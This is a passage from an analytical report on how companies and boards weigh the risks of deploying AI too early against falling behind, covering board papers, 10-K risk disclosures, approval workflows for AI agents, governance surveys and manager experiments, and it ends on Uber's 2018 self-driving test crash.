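PwC's guidance comes closer to comparing the two risks. It advises boards to make management say where the company will lead with AI, where it will lag and where it will leave a business. PwC calls lagging "a conscious choice", which can make sense if the business case is weak, the company isn't ready or the market is immature. This gives managers a respectable way to propose waiting. But PwC also tells boards to ask whether the company is moving boldly and fast enough, without also telling them to ask whether it is moving too fast.

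According to the same guidance, S&P 500 companies that invested more than 0.5% of their revenue in AI beat their sector's median shareholder return by 21% from 2022 to 2025, while those that invested less fell 2% short. The figures exclude companies that build AI models and chips. The difference could alarm a cautious board, because directors could easily take it for the cost of delay.

But the heavier investors may have been successful before they spent on AI, as in other comparisons of this kind. Their revenue growth also beat their sector's median by only 3%, so part of the 21% may reflect what shareholders hoped AI would do. PwC warns against treating the result as a reason simply to spend more, but the figure doesn't show which project to fund or when.

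Sugue (2026), in *AI adoption outpaces governance, legal leaders warn*, reports on a November 2026 survey of about 200 general counsel and other senior lawyers by the Diligent Institute and the law firm Wilson Sonsini. About two thirds said their teams check AI vendors and assess legal problems such as privacy, but only 23% said those teams regularly brief the board or senior leadership on AI risks. IT, security and data departments handle oversight more often than legal teams do. A board may therefore hear whether the claims agent is secure, but not that quickly approving its denials could breach the insurer's contracts.

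The lawyers rated their boards' readiness to oversee AI risk at 2.9 out of 5 on average. Nearly 60% said adoption was moving faster than governance, and 41% had yet to reach a basic governance framework. These answers fit the hypothesis that companies deploy AI too early, but they could also reflect slow governance, and looking for legal trouble is part of a general counsel's job. Sugue does not report any question about the harm of adopting too late.

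Even a board that is given good information may struggle to question it. In PwC's 2026 survey, 71% of directors said their boards needed stronger AI skills. *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026) reports on a PwC survey in which boards had a low opinion of the information behind their companies' AI strategy, and directors didn't understand how AI works or creates value. Such directors can't easily challenge a manager's estimate of harm or lost business, and may defer to whoever sounds most confident.

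Outsiders can rarely check how a board oversees AI. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) describes a review of more than 3,000 US companies by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. Only 245 of the companies, at most about 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI. Other boards may well discuss AI without disclosing it.

### AI in annual reports

US listed companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the SEC. Its Risk Factors section, Item 1A, must set out the most significant risks to the company and its securities. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports from more than 7,000 companies for 2020 to 2024.

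The Maastricht University researchers used a program to find sentences containing terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". They checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI. The program could still miss sentences that described AI in other words, so the counts are probably a little low.

The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, with most of the increase after 2022. The share that mentioned it in the section describing their business grew more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%. By 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not as part of their business, while 7% mentioned it only as part of their business.

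Those 26% are not necessarily worried about their own AI, since a bank that uses none can still warn about criminals who use AI to attack it. Another reason for the imbalance, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest, is that the SEC has acted against companies that exaggerate their AI. A company takes little risk by warning about AI, but it may have to prove any boasts about its own.

Two of the researchers read the 2024 reports of 50 companies to find out what the warnings were about. Twenty were a random sample, ten were the largest US technology companies, and twenty had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time that year without describing it as part of their business. The researchers sorted 444 sentences into four kinds of risk, and a sentence could belong to more than one. "Societal" risks included discrimination, privacy breaches, misuse and AI systems that fail.

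| Kind of risk | Random sample | Largest technology companies | First mention in 2024 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 8 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Competitive | 6 | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| Societal | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Reputational | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each figure is the average number of sentences per report. The overall column appears to give the three groups equal weight, so ten technology giants count for as much as 20 ordinary companies. Weighting every company equally would lower the averages to about 10, 7, 4 and 2, in the same order.

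The averages also don't match the total number of sentences coded. Fifty reports averaging 11 sentences on legal risk would contain 550 such sentences, but the researchers coded only 444 sentences of all kinds. They may have counted a sentence more than once if it matched several subcategories. The table is therefore a better guide to how the risks rank than to how much companies wrote about each.

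### Does "competitive" mean falling behind?

Companies wrote more about competitive risk than about societal risk, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues defined competitive risk broadly. Their definition covers the fear of adopting AI too slowly and of losing customers to new AI companies, as well as the large and uncertain investments that AI requires. A company that fears wasting money on AI has a reason to wait, so the greater attention to competitive risk doesn't necessarily mean that companies worry more about falling behind than about causing harm.

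Legal risk also combines liability for harm with the cost of complying with new rules and uncertainty about what those rules mean. If the insurer warned that policyholders might sue over wrongful denials, the researchers could count the sentence as legal risk, although it describes a deployment harm.

The two coders found competitive risk the hardest to recognise. Working separately, they agreed on 82% of the sentences, compared with 90% for legal risk, 93% for societal risk and 95.5% for reputational risk. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is

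κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 if two coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. For competitive risk it was 0.60, which means that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement:

(0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.60.

The other three kinds of risk scored between 0.75 and 0.82. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion, so the final labels are probably better than their first attempts. But the category closest to inaction risk is the least reliable, and a different pair of readers might have put the average somewhat above or below eight sentences.

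No company in the sample mentioned AI's environmental harm, the jobs and livelihoods it may displace, dangerous AI capabilities, the pollution of public information with AI-generated material, or the risks of several AI systems interacting. The last omission matters to companies that use AI agents, because their agents may soon negotiate with other companies' agents. The sample is too small to show that no US company mentions these harms.

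The gap exists partly because companies have to disclose risks that are material to themselves or their investors. A report can therefore leave out external harm and still meet every legal requirement.

### Counts of large companies

*7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, by the business research group The Conference Board, reports that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, gives the 2024 share as 58%. In a later Conference Board count, published in PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), the 2025 share was 83%. The first count included only reports available by 15 August 2025, so later filings may explain some of the difference.

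Most of the reports behind the Conference Board's 72% came out in the same months as those behind the Maastricht study's 43%. The Conference Board looked only at very large companies, which face more publicity and lawsuits, while the Maastricht study included thousands of small ones.

Reputational risk ranked last in the Maastricht sample but first for The Conference Board, which found it at 38% of companies. The Conference Board counted companies rather than sentences, and it included several kinds of problems under reputation, such as AI projects that fail to deliver and mistakes in front of customers. Vien also lists competitive threats among the reputational risks, so the same warning could appear under reputation in one study and under competition in the other.

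The Conference Board's summary has no heading for the risk of falling behind. Its two headings that mention adoption both cover risks of adopting AI. "Implementation and adoption", at 45 companies, covers damage to a company's reputation when AI projects disappoint, and "Technology adoption", at eight companies, covers high costs and poor returns. A reader who relied on this count would think that large companies hardly worry about delay, but the Maastricht table might lead the same reader to think they worry about it more than about harm.

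### Why a list of risks hides their weights

Companies can state both risks in the same report. In the Maastricht study, some warned that they might not adopt AI fast enough, and many warned about cyberattacks, privacy breaches or unreliable systems. The IT services company Cognizant came close to connecting the two risks when it warned that testing new AI for security, accuracy and bias can be "complex, costly, and potentially impact our profit margins". Investors can't tell from this how much Cognizant would spend on testing before choosing to launch with less.

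Other warnings are vaguer. Meta, which owns Facebook, gave one that nearly any company could give. It wrote that there are "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and that AI might not benefit its business.

A simple calculation shows why companies disclose so many risks. Let p be the increase in the chance of a lawsuit if a company leaves a risk out, L the cost of the lawsuit, and k the cost of including the warning. The company includes it if

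pL > k.

Suppose leaving out a risk raises the chance of a $4 million settlement by half a percentage point. Omitting it then has an expected cost of $20,000. If a lawyer would charge $5,000 to write a paragraph about the risk, the insurer should include it.

This condition doesn't include the size of the risk itself, although a larger risk may raise p or L. In the earlier invented register, the insurer expected to lose $60 million a year from falling behind and $2.4 million from the agent's mistakes. Both risks would easily pass the test, and the insurer might give each a paragraph of the same length. A reader then couldn't tell that the insurer considered one risk 25 times as large as the other.

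*What Corporate America Fears About AI* (National Law Review, 2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive." A company can safely name a risk in general terms, but describing it in detail may expose the company legally. If the insurer wrote that its agent wrongly denied 3% of valid claims in testing, policyholders could use the sentence against it in court. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that fear of liability may discourage companies from admitting technical limitations. They also found that the largest technology companies often blamed societal risks on others, such as people who misuse their models, and rarely acknowledged their own part.

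Admitting a fear of falling behind is less risky for a company than admitting that its AI could cause harm, because a warning about faster rivals gives injured customers nothing to use against it. This could make companies more specific about competition than about harm, even if they take both equally seriously. The Maastricht researchers didn't measure how specific the warnings were, so this is a conjecture.

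The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found that large European companies also began to disclose AI risks much more often after 2023, so American lawsuits can't explain the whole trend. AI became more important in those years, and companies may also copy one another's wording. Either would raise the number of warnings without showing how any company ranks its risks.

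Stricter disclosure rules would help only up to a point. The SEC has asked companies to disclose risks specific to their own business, and investors would learn from more detailed warnings which AI systems a company relies on and what it does to control them. They wouldn't learn what the company gave up to reduce a risk. Someone would need to see the options that managers put to the board, and which one the board chose, to know that.

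### What a board paper would need to show

PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026) reports that 82% of directors saw room to improve their board materials and 81% thought their boards could challenge management's strategy more effectively. Directors suggested clearer metrics, scenarios, comparisons with other companies, and alternatives with their trade-offs.

For the claims agent, the paper should compare the options side by side over the same period. The table is an invented example, with expected values in millions of dollars over three years.

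| | Launch now | Pilot for six months, then launch | Wait a year, then launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Cost of the pilot | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Harm the insurer pays for | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Profit lost to faster rivals | 0 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Value to the insurer | 4.2 | 3.7 to 4.5 | 1.4 to 3.0 |
| Harm to others that the insurer doesn't pay for | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

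A pilot is better for the insurer than waiting a year, because it would learn more about the old roofs it insures from a trial than from watching other companies. Launching now is better than a pilot only if the insurer would otherwise lose more than $0.4 million of profit to faster rivals. The size of that loss is uncertain, so directors could use the meeting to discuss the evidence for it, such as how many customers left the last time a competitor sped up its payments.

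The last row shows that even if the pilot cost the insurer $0.9 million in lost profit, launching now would be worth only $0.5 million more to the insurer than piloting, and would cause $2.7 million more harm to other people. The law lets the board decide how much that harm should matter, but directors can consider the figure only if the board paper includes it.

The $60 million the insurer fears losing to AI in general belongs in a separate strategy paper, where the board could compare the claims agent with better pricing, fraud detection or a merger.

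Each estimate needs a source and a range. If the head of claims produced all the figures, they may understate the harm and overstate the lost profit. The risk officer could estimate the harm, the sales department could estimate how many customers would be lost, and somebody with no stake in the launch could check both. In its 2025 survey report, PwC advises executives to include uncertainty, scenarios and failures in board papers, as well as successes. For the insurer, that would mean reporting the old roofs that the agent misread in testing and the customers who have already left because payments were slow.

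Directors also need to see results after they decide. PwC advises boards not to rely only on activity measures, such as the number of users, because these may reflect experimentation or misuse more than value. If the board chose a pilot, the paper should set the triggers for launching or reconsidering, and the date when directors will review the results.

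## How AI projects are approved when controls lag behind

Most AI projects don't get their own board paper and are reviewed lower down in the company. A sponsor asks for permission, and specialists in risk, law and security decide what to require. The process varies, but a company typically takes in the proposal, assigns it a risk tier, runs a pilot and decides whether to approve the project. It then monitors approved projects and withdraws them if things go wrong. The sponsor may ask for exceptions during this process.

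### From proposal to withdrawal

At the insurer, the head of claims starts with an intake form that describes the agent, the data it will use and the benefits she expects. She wants quick approval, so she has reason to describe the project narrowly. The risk officer wants to hear about the project before she signs a contract with a supplier, because a refusal after that wastes money. The head of claims will probably first raise inaction risk at this stage, in a line of the business case about rivals that pay claims faster.

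A committee can better judge which AI projects are too risky when it compares several proposals. *Making the Right Thing* (2025), a study of how practitioners choose among early ideas for AI products, found that comparing ideas helped them separate high-risk ones from safer ones worth refining. The practitioners rejected some ideas, mainly on ethical grounds, before anyone had paid to build them. Comparing proposals can also help a committee see that rejecting one doesn't mean giving up on AI.

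The reviewers then assign the project a risk tier, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. A tool that drafts letters might need only a manager's signature, while a system that decides claims might need a security test, a legal opinion and a committee's approval. The head of claims, who wants a low tier, can legitimately get one by having the agent recommend decisions instead of making them. But she can also get one by calling the agent an adviser even though her assessors will approve nearly everything it recommends. The risk officer therefore needs to know how staff will use the system as well as what it can do. How fast rivals move doesn't affect how dangerous the agent is, though a sponsor may still argue that the reviews for a high tier would take too long.

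The pilot comes next. The head of claims would like the agent to succeed on simple claims with enthusiastic staff, and she may warn that a longer trial will let rivals get ahead. The risk officer wants a trial the agent could fail, one that includes claims involving old roofs and has a pass mark set in advance.

Even a well-designed trial may have little influence on the decision to deploy. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese online-shopping company Alibaba with 647 randomly selected customer service workers and more than 680,000 chats. For 17 days in August 2024, some of the workers supervised an AI agent on suitable chats. The trial ended on 31 August, and Alibaba rolled out the agent to all its customer service workers the next day. Managers may have followed the results during the trial, but nobody could have analysed the complete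 trial before the rollout.

Whoever approves an AI project has to weigh the assessment results against the harm of further delay. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for companies that develop medical AI, recommends a formal meeting with written records. If the participants don't think the system is good enough, they set new measures and repeat the assessment. The meeting should include a leader responsible for balancing the algorithm's risks against the needs of the business. The risk of not adopting AI should be discussed there too, because one person hears both cases and is accountable for the decision. For example, a head of claims might want approval without conditions, while the risk officer wants any conditions in writing.

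Suppose the committee requires an automatic log of the agent's decisions, but the supplier needs four more months to build it. The head of claims may ask for an exception, which is permission to launch without a required control. Her argument from inaction risk is most persuasive at this point, because the agent has passed every other test and she can estimate what each week of delay costs. The risk officer might agree if employees check a sample of denials by hand, a senior executive signs the exception, and it expires on a fixed date so that operating without the log doesn't become normal practice.

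After the launch, the head of claims will mostly watch speed and cost, and the risk officer will want figures on wrongful denials and complaints. But the scrutiny may stop once the project is approved. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six agencies, who generally didn't see governance as continuing once a system was in use. They consulted the compliance specialists when something specific happened, such as a new project, a new kind of data or a new feature. If the insurer worked the same way, a hailstorm that brought in many unfamiliar photographs would not lead to a new review.

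Finally, somebody needs the power to switch the agent off. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and named clinicians could stop its use if it behaved abnormally. The insurer's risk officer would want the same power. But by this stage the head of claims may have let most of her assessors go, and she can truthfully argue that customers would wait months for their money without the agent. Keeping a few assessors for the first year would make it possible to withdraw the agent, but would also reduce the savings that justified the project.

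### What agents change

This path suits software that does one thing in one place. COSO's 2026 paper on generative AI treats autonomous task execution as a separate category, but that category could cover both an agent that sorts the post and one that pays claims. The important difference between them is what each is permitted to do. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, gives the example of a purchasing agent. Letting it read a supplier's catalogue is a different decision from letting it place orders, which calls for spending limits, records and a way to interrupt mistakes. If a committee approves "a purchasing agent" without listing its permissions, the main decision, what the agent may do, is left to whoever sets it up.

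Agents also carry out long chains of actions. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent and nobody corrects a mistake, a ten-step task succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90,

and a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. A committee that tested the steps separately would expect 1% of them to fail, and might be surprised when nearly two in five of the longer tasks went wrong.

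The faster an agent works, the less time employees have to react to an error. If a fault makes the agent issue a duplicate payment of $1,000 every ten seconds, and an alert takes an hour to reach an employee, the insurer will have paid out $360,000 by mistake. A clerk who made the same error every ten minutes would have paid out $6,000 in that hour. A cap of $20,000 an hour, built into the payment system, would stop the agent after just over three minutes.

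AI agents can act too fast for people to approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. A company can then relax approvals as the agent proves reliable, but only for the kind of task on which it has done so. An insurer, for example, can learn little from a thousand correct payments about whether an agent denies claims fairly.

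Agents often work across departments, so it can be unclear who owns them. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 3,221 executives in Europe and the Middle East. Nearly all (98%) said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked who was responsible for an agent's bad outcomes, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. In IBM's June survey of 2,000 senior technology executives (IBM, 2026), two thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control.

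Giving an agent a job title may make this worse. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from BCG, in which managers reviewed work less carefully when they thought of the AI as a colleague. They were also 44% more likely to pass the work on for further review instead of checking it themselves, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*. Passing it on gives no protection if the next reviewer also assumes that someone else will check.

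Some agents never go through intake. The insurer may have approved a document system two years ago, and an update may now add an agent that can send emails and edit customer records. Because the update isn't a new project, nobody fills in an intake form. In IBM's September survey, 54% of executives admitted gaps or limitations in how their governance covered AI used by important suppliers and partners, and only 21% said they continuously monitored such risks.

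A supplier can also disrupt a tested agent by changing its underlying model. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that a newer model can break an agent whose instructions and tests fit the old one, and that some teams keep old models running for this reason. The insurer could require suppliers to give notice of such changes and to leave new capabilities switched off until it has reviewed them, though this would delay some useful features for its staff.

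### Pressing on within limits

In its September survey, IBM also asked executives what happens when an organisation wants to deploy AI before its governance is ready. 56% said they continue within agreed risk limits while governance adapts, and 33% said they delay until it is ready. All worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in six European countries, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. The polling firm Censuswide questioned them between 14 and 24 September.

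The 56% can't all be counted as premature deployments, since a launch within tight limits may be little more than a pilot. The answer also sounds responsible, and an executive whose company had only vague limits could choose it in good faith. IBM doesn't define the limits in its summary or say how often companies broke them.

Another result suggests that many of these limits aren't based on an estimate of losses. Only 37% of executives said their organisation had a formal, board-reviewed figure for the financial risk created by gaps in its AI governance. Since 56% continue, at least 19% of the whole sample must be continuing without such a figure. These organisations may have sensible limits of another kind, such as a ban on using customer data, but their boards can't easily compare the risk with the profit they would lose by waiting.

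In an IBM survey, 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. These incidents included agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions and security breaches. Of those affected, 40% reported changing their AI governance policy or framework in response, so about 48% of the whole sample had an incident but reported no such change.

Nordqvist points out that an organisation may have responded with training or a software fix, so this is not necessarily negligence. A sound policy may not need rewriting just because an employee ignored it. The 80% also depends on how fully errors are reported within a company. A company that reports every small error to senior management will record more incidents than one whose managers hide them.

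IBM contrasts the 35% of companies that run agents in production with the 37% that said their governance was built to scale with agents. These percentages don't show how many companies run agents without suitable governance, because the 35% could all be among the 37%, or none of them could be. It is more worrying that 75% expected agents to have some autonomy over decisions by 2027. Even if the 75% includes all of the 37%, at least 38% of the sample expect autonomous agents and don't yet have governance designed for them.

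IBM sells AI systems, consulting and software for governing AI, so it gains if customers keep deploying AI and worry about their controls. IBM's survey didn't include what companies lost by delaying, or whether those that continued had more serious incidents than those that waited. Without that comparison, the survey shows that continuing is common, but not that it is a mistake.

### Who decides in practice

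Most interview and survey research on how these decisions get made covers companies that build AI products. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product management jobs in several countries. Product managers decide much of what a team builds and when it goes to customers. Engineers and ethicists tend to regard them as gatekeepers, but the managers described themselves as upholding standards their leaders had set.

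Some assumed that another team had already dealt with the risks. One said he was trusting that colleagues had approved a tool before it reached him. Another said that promotions depended heavily on shipping products, so someone who held one back could lose out. The survey shows which checks people carried out:

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Documentation and other transparency measures | 30.7% |
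| Testing for bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Attacking the system to find its weaknesses | 14.2% |
| None of the listed practices | 19.8% |

The most common check was also among the cheapest. A specialist team may have done the testing, and some respondents only used AI in their own work, so the low figures don't prove that most products were released untested.

People whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of attacking a system to test it. The ratio of probabilities is smaller. For example, if 4% of people without a policy ran such tests, about 38% of people with one would. Companies that care about safety may be more likely both to write policies and to test, so writing a policy alone might increase testing by much less.

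*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. More than 120 mentioned that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Leaders frequently pushed back when this work would cost money or delay a launch, and start-ups found it harder to support than large technology companies did. This is the best evidence that companies put speed ahead of approval checks. But many of the people interviewed do responsible-AI work and may overstate how much it is neglected, since specialists in most fields think their own work deserves more time and staff.

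Deng and colleagues also found that companies have created specialist jobs and regular procedures since the early studies, and that some now judge employees partly on how well they document their tests. But some employees feared that documentation was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Completed forms therefore may not show whether anyone changed a system because of a risk.

The German officials described nearly the opposite problem. Specialists in data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility had considerable authority and could veto projects. Officials often called the relationship adversarial, and projects went through slow rounds of revision before approval. Some said they censored themselves by cutting back projects before the specialists saw them.

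Those cuts could have removed dangerous features or useful ones. A count of refusals would include neither, because the sponsors had already dropped them. Schmitz and colleagues conducted only six interviews, all in the public sector, so they can't show how common this is, and a company with competitors may behave differently. Officials whose teams included the specialists from the start reported smoother reviews and more successful projects.

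Pan and colleagues studied agents that had already been approved. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed people working on 86 others in production or pilot use. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% were evaluated mainly by people. Interviewees said they launched agents inside the company first, where mistakes mattered less and staff could watch more closely.

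These teams were continuing within limits, in a way that others could check, and they accepted less capable agents in return for more control. But three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions in use. The sample also favours agents that worked, since a company that had abandoned a harmful one would have had no agent in use to report on. Agents have become much more capable since 2025, and companies may now allow them longer chains of steps.

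An approved system can still go unused. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed experts in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. They found that the personal consequences of a decision were among the factors that shaped whether these experts consulted AI. A claims assessor who expects blame for an AI agent's errors may ignore its advice. In that case, a sponsor who blames the approval committee for slow adoption would be mistaken about the cause.

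Counts of the projects companies refuse, delay or withdraw are hard to find. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. Because evidence from real managers is scarce, *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) used a language model to play executives, middle managers and system owners applying NIST's framework to lending. The model's 120 responses may suggest where the framework is hard to use, but models' play in the AI race experiment showed that they are unreliable stand-ins for people.

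### Experiments with managers

A few experiments have tested what changes managers' willingness to adopt AI. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025), 1,995 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom each watched a video of about two minutes that covered evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it replaces workers, or neutral facts about AI companies.

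The video on job losses cut managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the neutral group's average. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already had a good opinion of AI. It did make some managers more eager to promote AI, mainly those whose teams used it little.

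A sponsor who gives middle managers more evidence of AI's benefits may not speed up adoption. The managers became more cautious after hearing about AI's effect on jobs, not about harm to customers, so they wouldn't necessarily be most cautious about the most dangerous systems. Merritt and colleagues measured only intentions, and a manager might still deploy a system if the chief executive ordered it.

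Rules can have a similar effect. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, showed different proposed regulations to more than a thousand American managers. Larsen, in *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, describes the result as a trade-off in which managers gave more importance to safety, privacy and bias but intended to adopt less AI. The experiment predates ChatGPT and can't show whether the uses the managers gave up were harmful or valuable.

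*The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers’ Ethical Decision-Making* (Domin and Klawitter, 2025) came closest to testing an approval decision. Domin and Klawitter asked people with management experience how likely they would be to deploy an AI system that screened people for education, jobs or government benefits. Some read that the system had "too much ethical risk", and others that it had a risk score of 25%. Those who saw the score were less willing to deploy it.

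The result suggests that showing managers a number can restrain them more than a general warning does. But the experiment treated deployment as the unethical choice, so it couldn't test whether a score helps people tell good systems from bad ones. A misleading score might deter them just as well. The researchers also excluded 145 of their 1,100 participants for failing checks on whether they had noticed the information, which could have made the groups less comparable if one lost more people than the other. Domin works for IBM.

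None of these experiments had managers choose between launching, piloting and waiting when money was at stake and the harm would fall on someone else. An experiment that did would provide much better evidence about premature deployment.

### Stalled pilots, slow reviews and unapproved tools

People who think approval takes too long often point to pilots that go nowhere. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) cites a 95% failure rate for company pilots and attributes it partly to the narrow evidence companies use to decide how to introduce AI. A company can usually try only one of several plans on its workforce, then waits months for results without learning how the others would have done.

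The 95% figure comes from another source, and "failure" can mean different things. A pilot that exposes a bad system and ends at low cost is useful. Suppose the insurer runs 20 pilots at $0.2 million each, and one leads to a system worth $6 million. The insurer makes a profit of $2 million even though 95% of its pilots failed. Better evidence of excessive caution would be pilots that reached their pass mark and then waited in a queue.

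Poor governance can delay AI approvals as easily as strict governance can. Help Net Security's *Everyone’s adopting AI, few are managing the risk* reports that AuditBoard, a company that sells risk management software, found that adoption slows when governance and ownership are unclear. AuditBoard also found that teams often drew up action plans without first recording the risk the plans were meant to address. A project's sponsor may wait weeks because three departments each think another should decide. In that case, clearer responsibility could make approval both faster and safer.

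Slow approval may also add to shadow AI, the unapproved use that COSO warned about in its 2026 paper. In IBM's June survey, as reported by IT-Online, 70% of technology executives said teams across the business were deploying technology faster than their departments could track, and 80% reported AI mandates from their chief executive. Slow approval could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that people under orders to use AI either don't think to ask or expect a refusal. Neither figure shows how much unapproved use would disappear if reviews took a week instead of three months.

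Chris Pesola, chief information officer of the American company Roush, told IBM that companies should try to make unapproved technology visible, rather than eliminate it, and help teams without slowing them down. A company could do this by approving low-risk tools in advance and telling staff which data they must keep out of them. The committee would then have more time to review the claims agent. This won't help if employees want a tool because it can read customer files that the approved tools can't.

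### When limits make early use worthwhile

Whether the insurer should continue within limits depends first on what the limits do. Suppose the claims agent saves $20 on each claim but wrongly denies one more valid claim in every hundred than human assessors would. Each wrongful denial does $4,000 of harm, of which the insurer bears 30%. Per claim, the extra harm is

0.01 × $4,000 = $40,

so the insurer gains $8 after paying its $12 share, while everyone together loses $20. Now suppose that on simple claims, such as broken windows, the agent makes only one extra wrongful denial in a thousand, with the same harm each time.

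| Use each week while controls catch up | Gain to the insurer | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 claims of all kinds | $8,000 | −$20,000 |
| 100 claims of all kinds | $800 | −$2,000 |
| 100 simple claims | $1,880 | $1,600 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

A cap on the number of claims shrinks the benefit and the harm in the same proportion. If the deployment does more harm than good, the cap leaves a smaller net loss, which is worth accepting only if the insurer learns enough from those 100 claims to justify it. Restricting the agent to simple claims changes the ratio of benefit to harm, so early use is worthwhile even if the insurer learns nothing.

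The limit also has to address the specific harm. A $1,000 cap on each payment protects the insurer from an agent that pays too much, but it doesn't help a family whose claim the agent refuses.

Companies also need to enforce the limits they set on agents, for example with a payment system that rejects any request after the 20th, because a written policy may not stop an agent when no one is watching. In IBM's September survey, 29% of executives expected to need the ability to halt agents immediately across the whole company by 2027. Some of the others may already have that ability. A company without it should allow agents to take only actions that can be reversed, because it may not be able to intervene in time to prevent harm.

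Delay also needs to be justified, because, as in Choi's security model, it helps mainly if the company uses the time to improve its controls. With shadow AI, the harm in the last row of the table won't be zero either. But a company whose limited launch is going well may lose its reason to finish those controls. The insurer could address both problems by letting the agent pay simple claims now, sending every proposed denial to an assessor, and ending the permission after four months unless the log is ready.

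## What the records of particular decisions show

Surveys and experiments show how managers tend to decide about AI, but not why a particular company went ahead or held back. Learning the reason requires an official inquiry, an internal document or a statement by someone involved, and for most decisions none of these is public.

An accident alone doesn't show that a company launched too early. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. According to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), Cruise stopped its driverless service in every market and its chief executive resigned. The outside review that Cruise released covers the crash and the company's subsequent dealings with regulators and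 the media, so it can't show whether Cruise had launched too early.

### Uber's second operator

In 2017 Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, with two employees in each car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. That autumn Uber simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person. Uber did this to put more test cars on the road, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

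Uber had already weakened other safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo cars' own emergency braking because the Volvo radar might have interfered with Uber's. When Uber's system detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. The operator was the remaining safeguard. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in that field.

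On 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time.

Suppose Uber has 100 operators, and each looks away from the road 5% of the time. In pairs, they can run 50 cars. If the two people in a car look away independently, both do so 0.25% of the time. Working alone, they can run 100 cars, each unwatched 5% of the time. Switching from pairs to single operators therefore doubles Uber's testing and multiplies its unwatched driving by 40. The real increase in unwatched driving was probably smaller, because the second person spent part of the time on a laptop.

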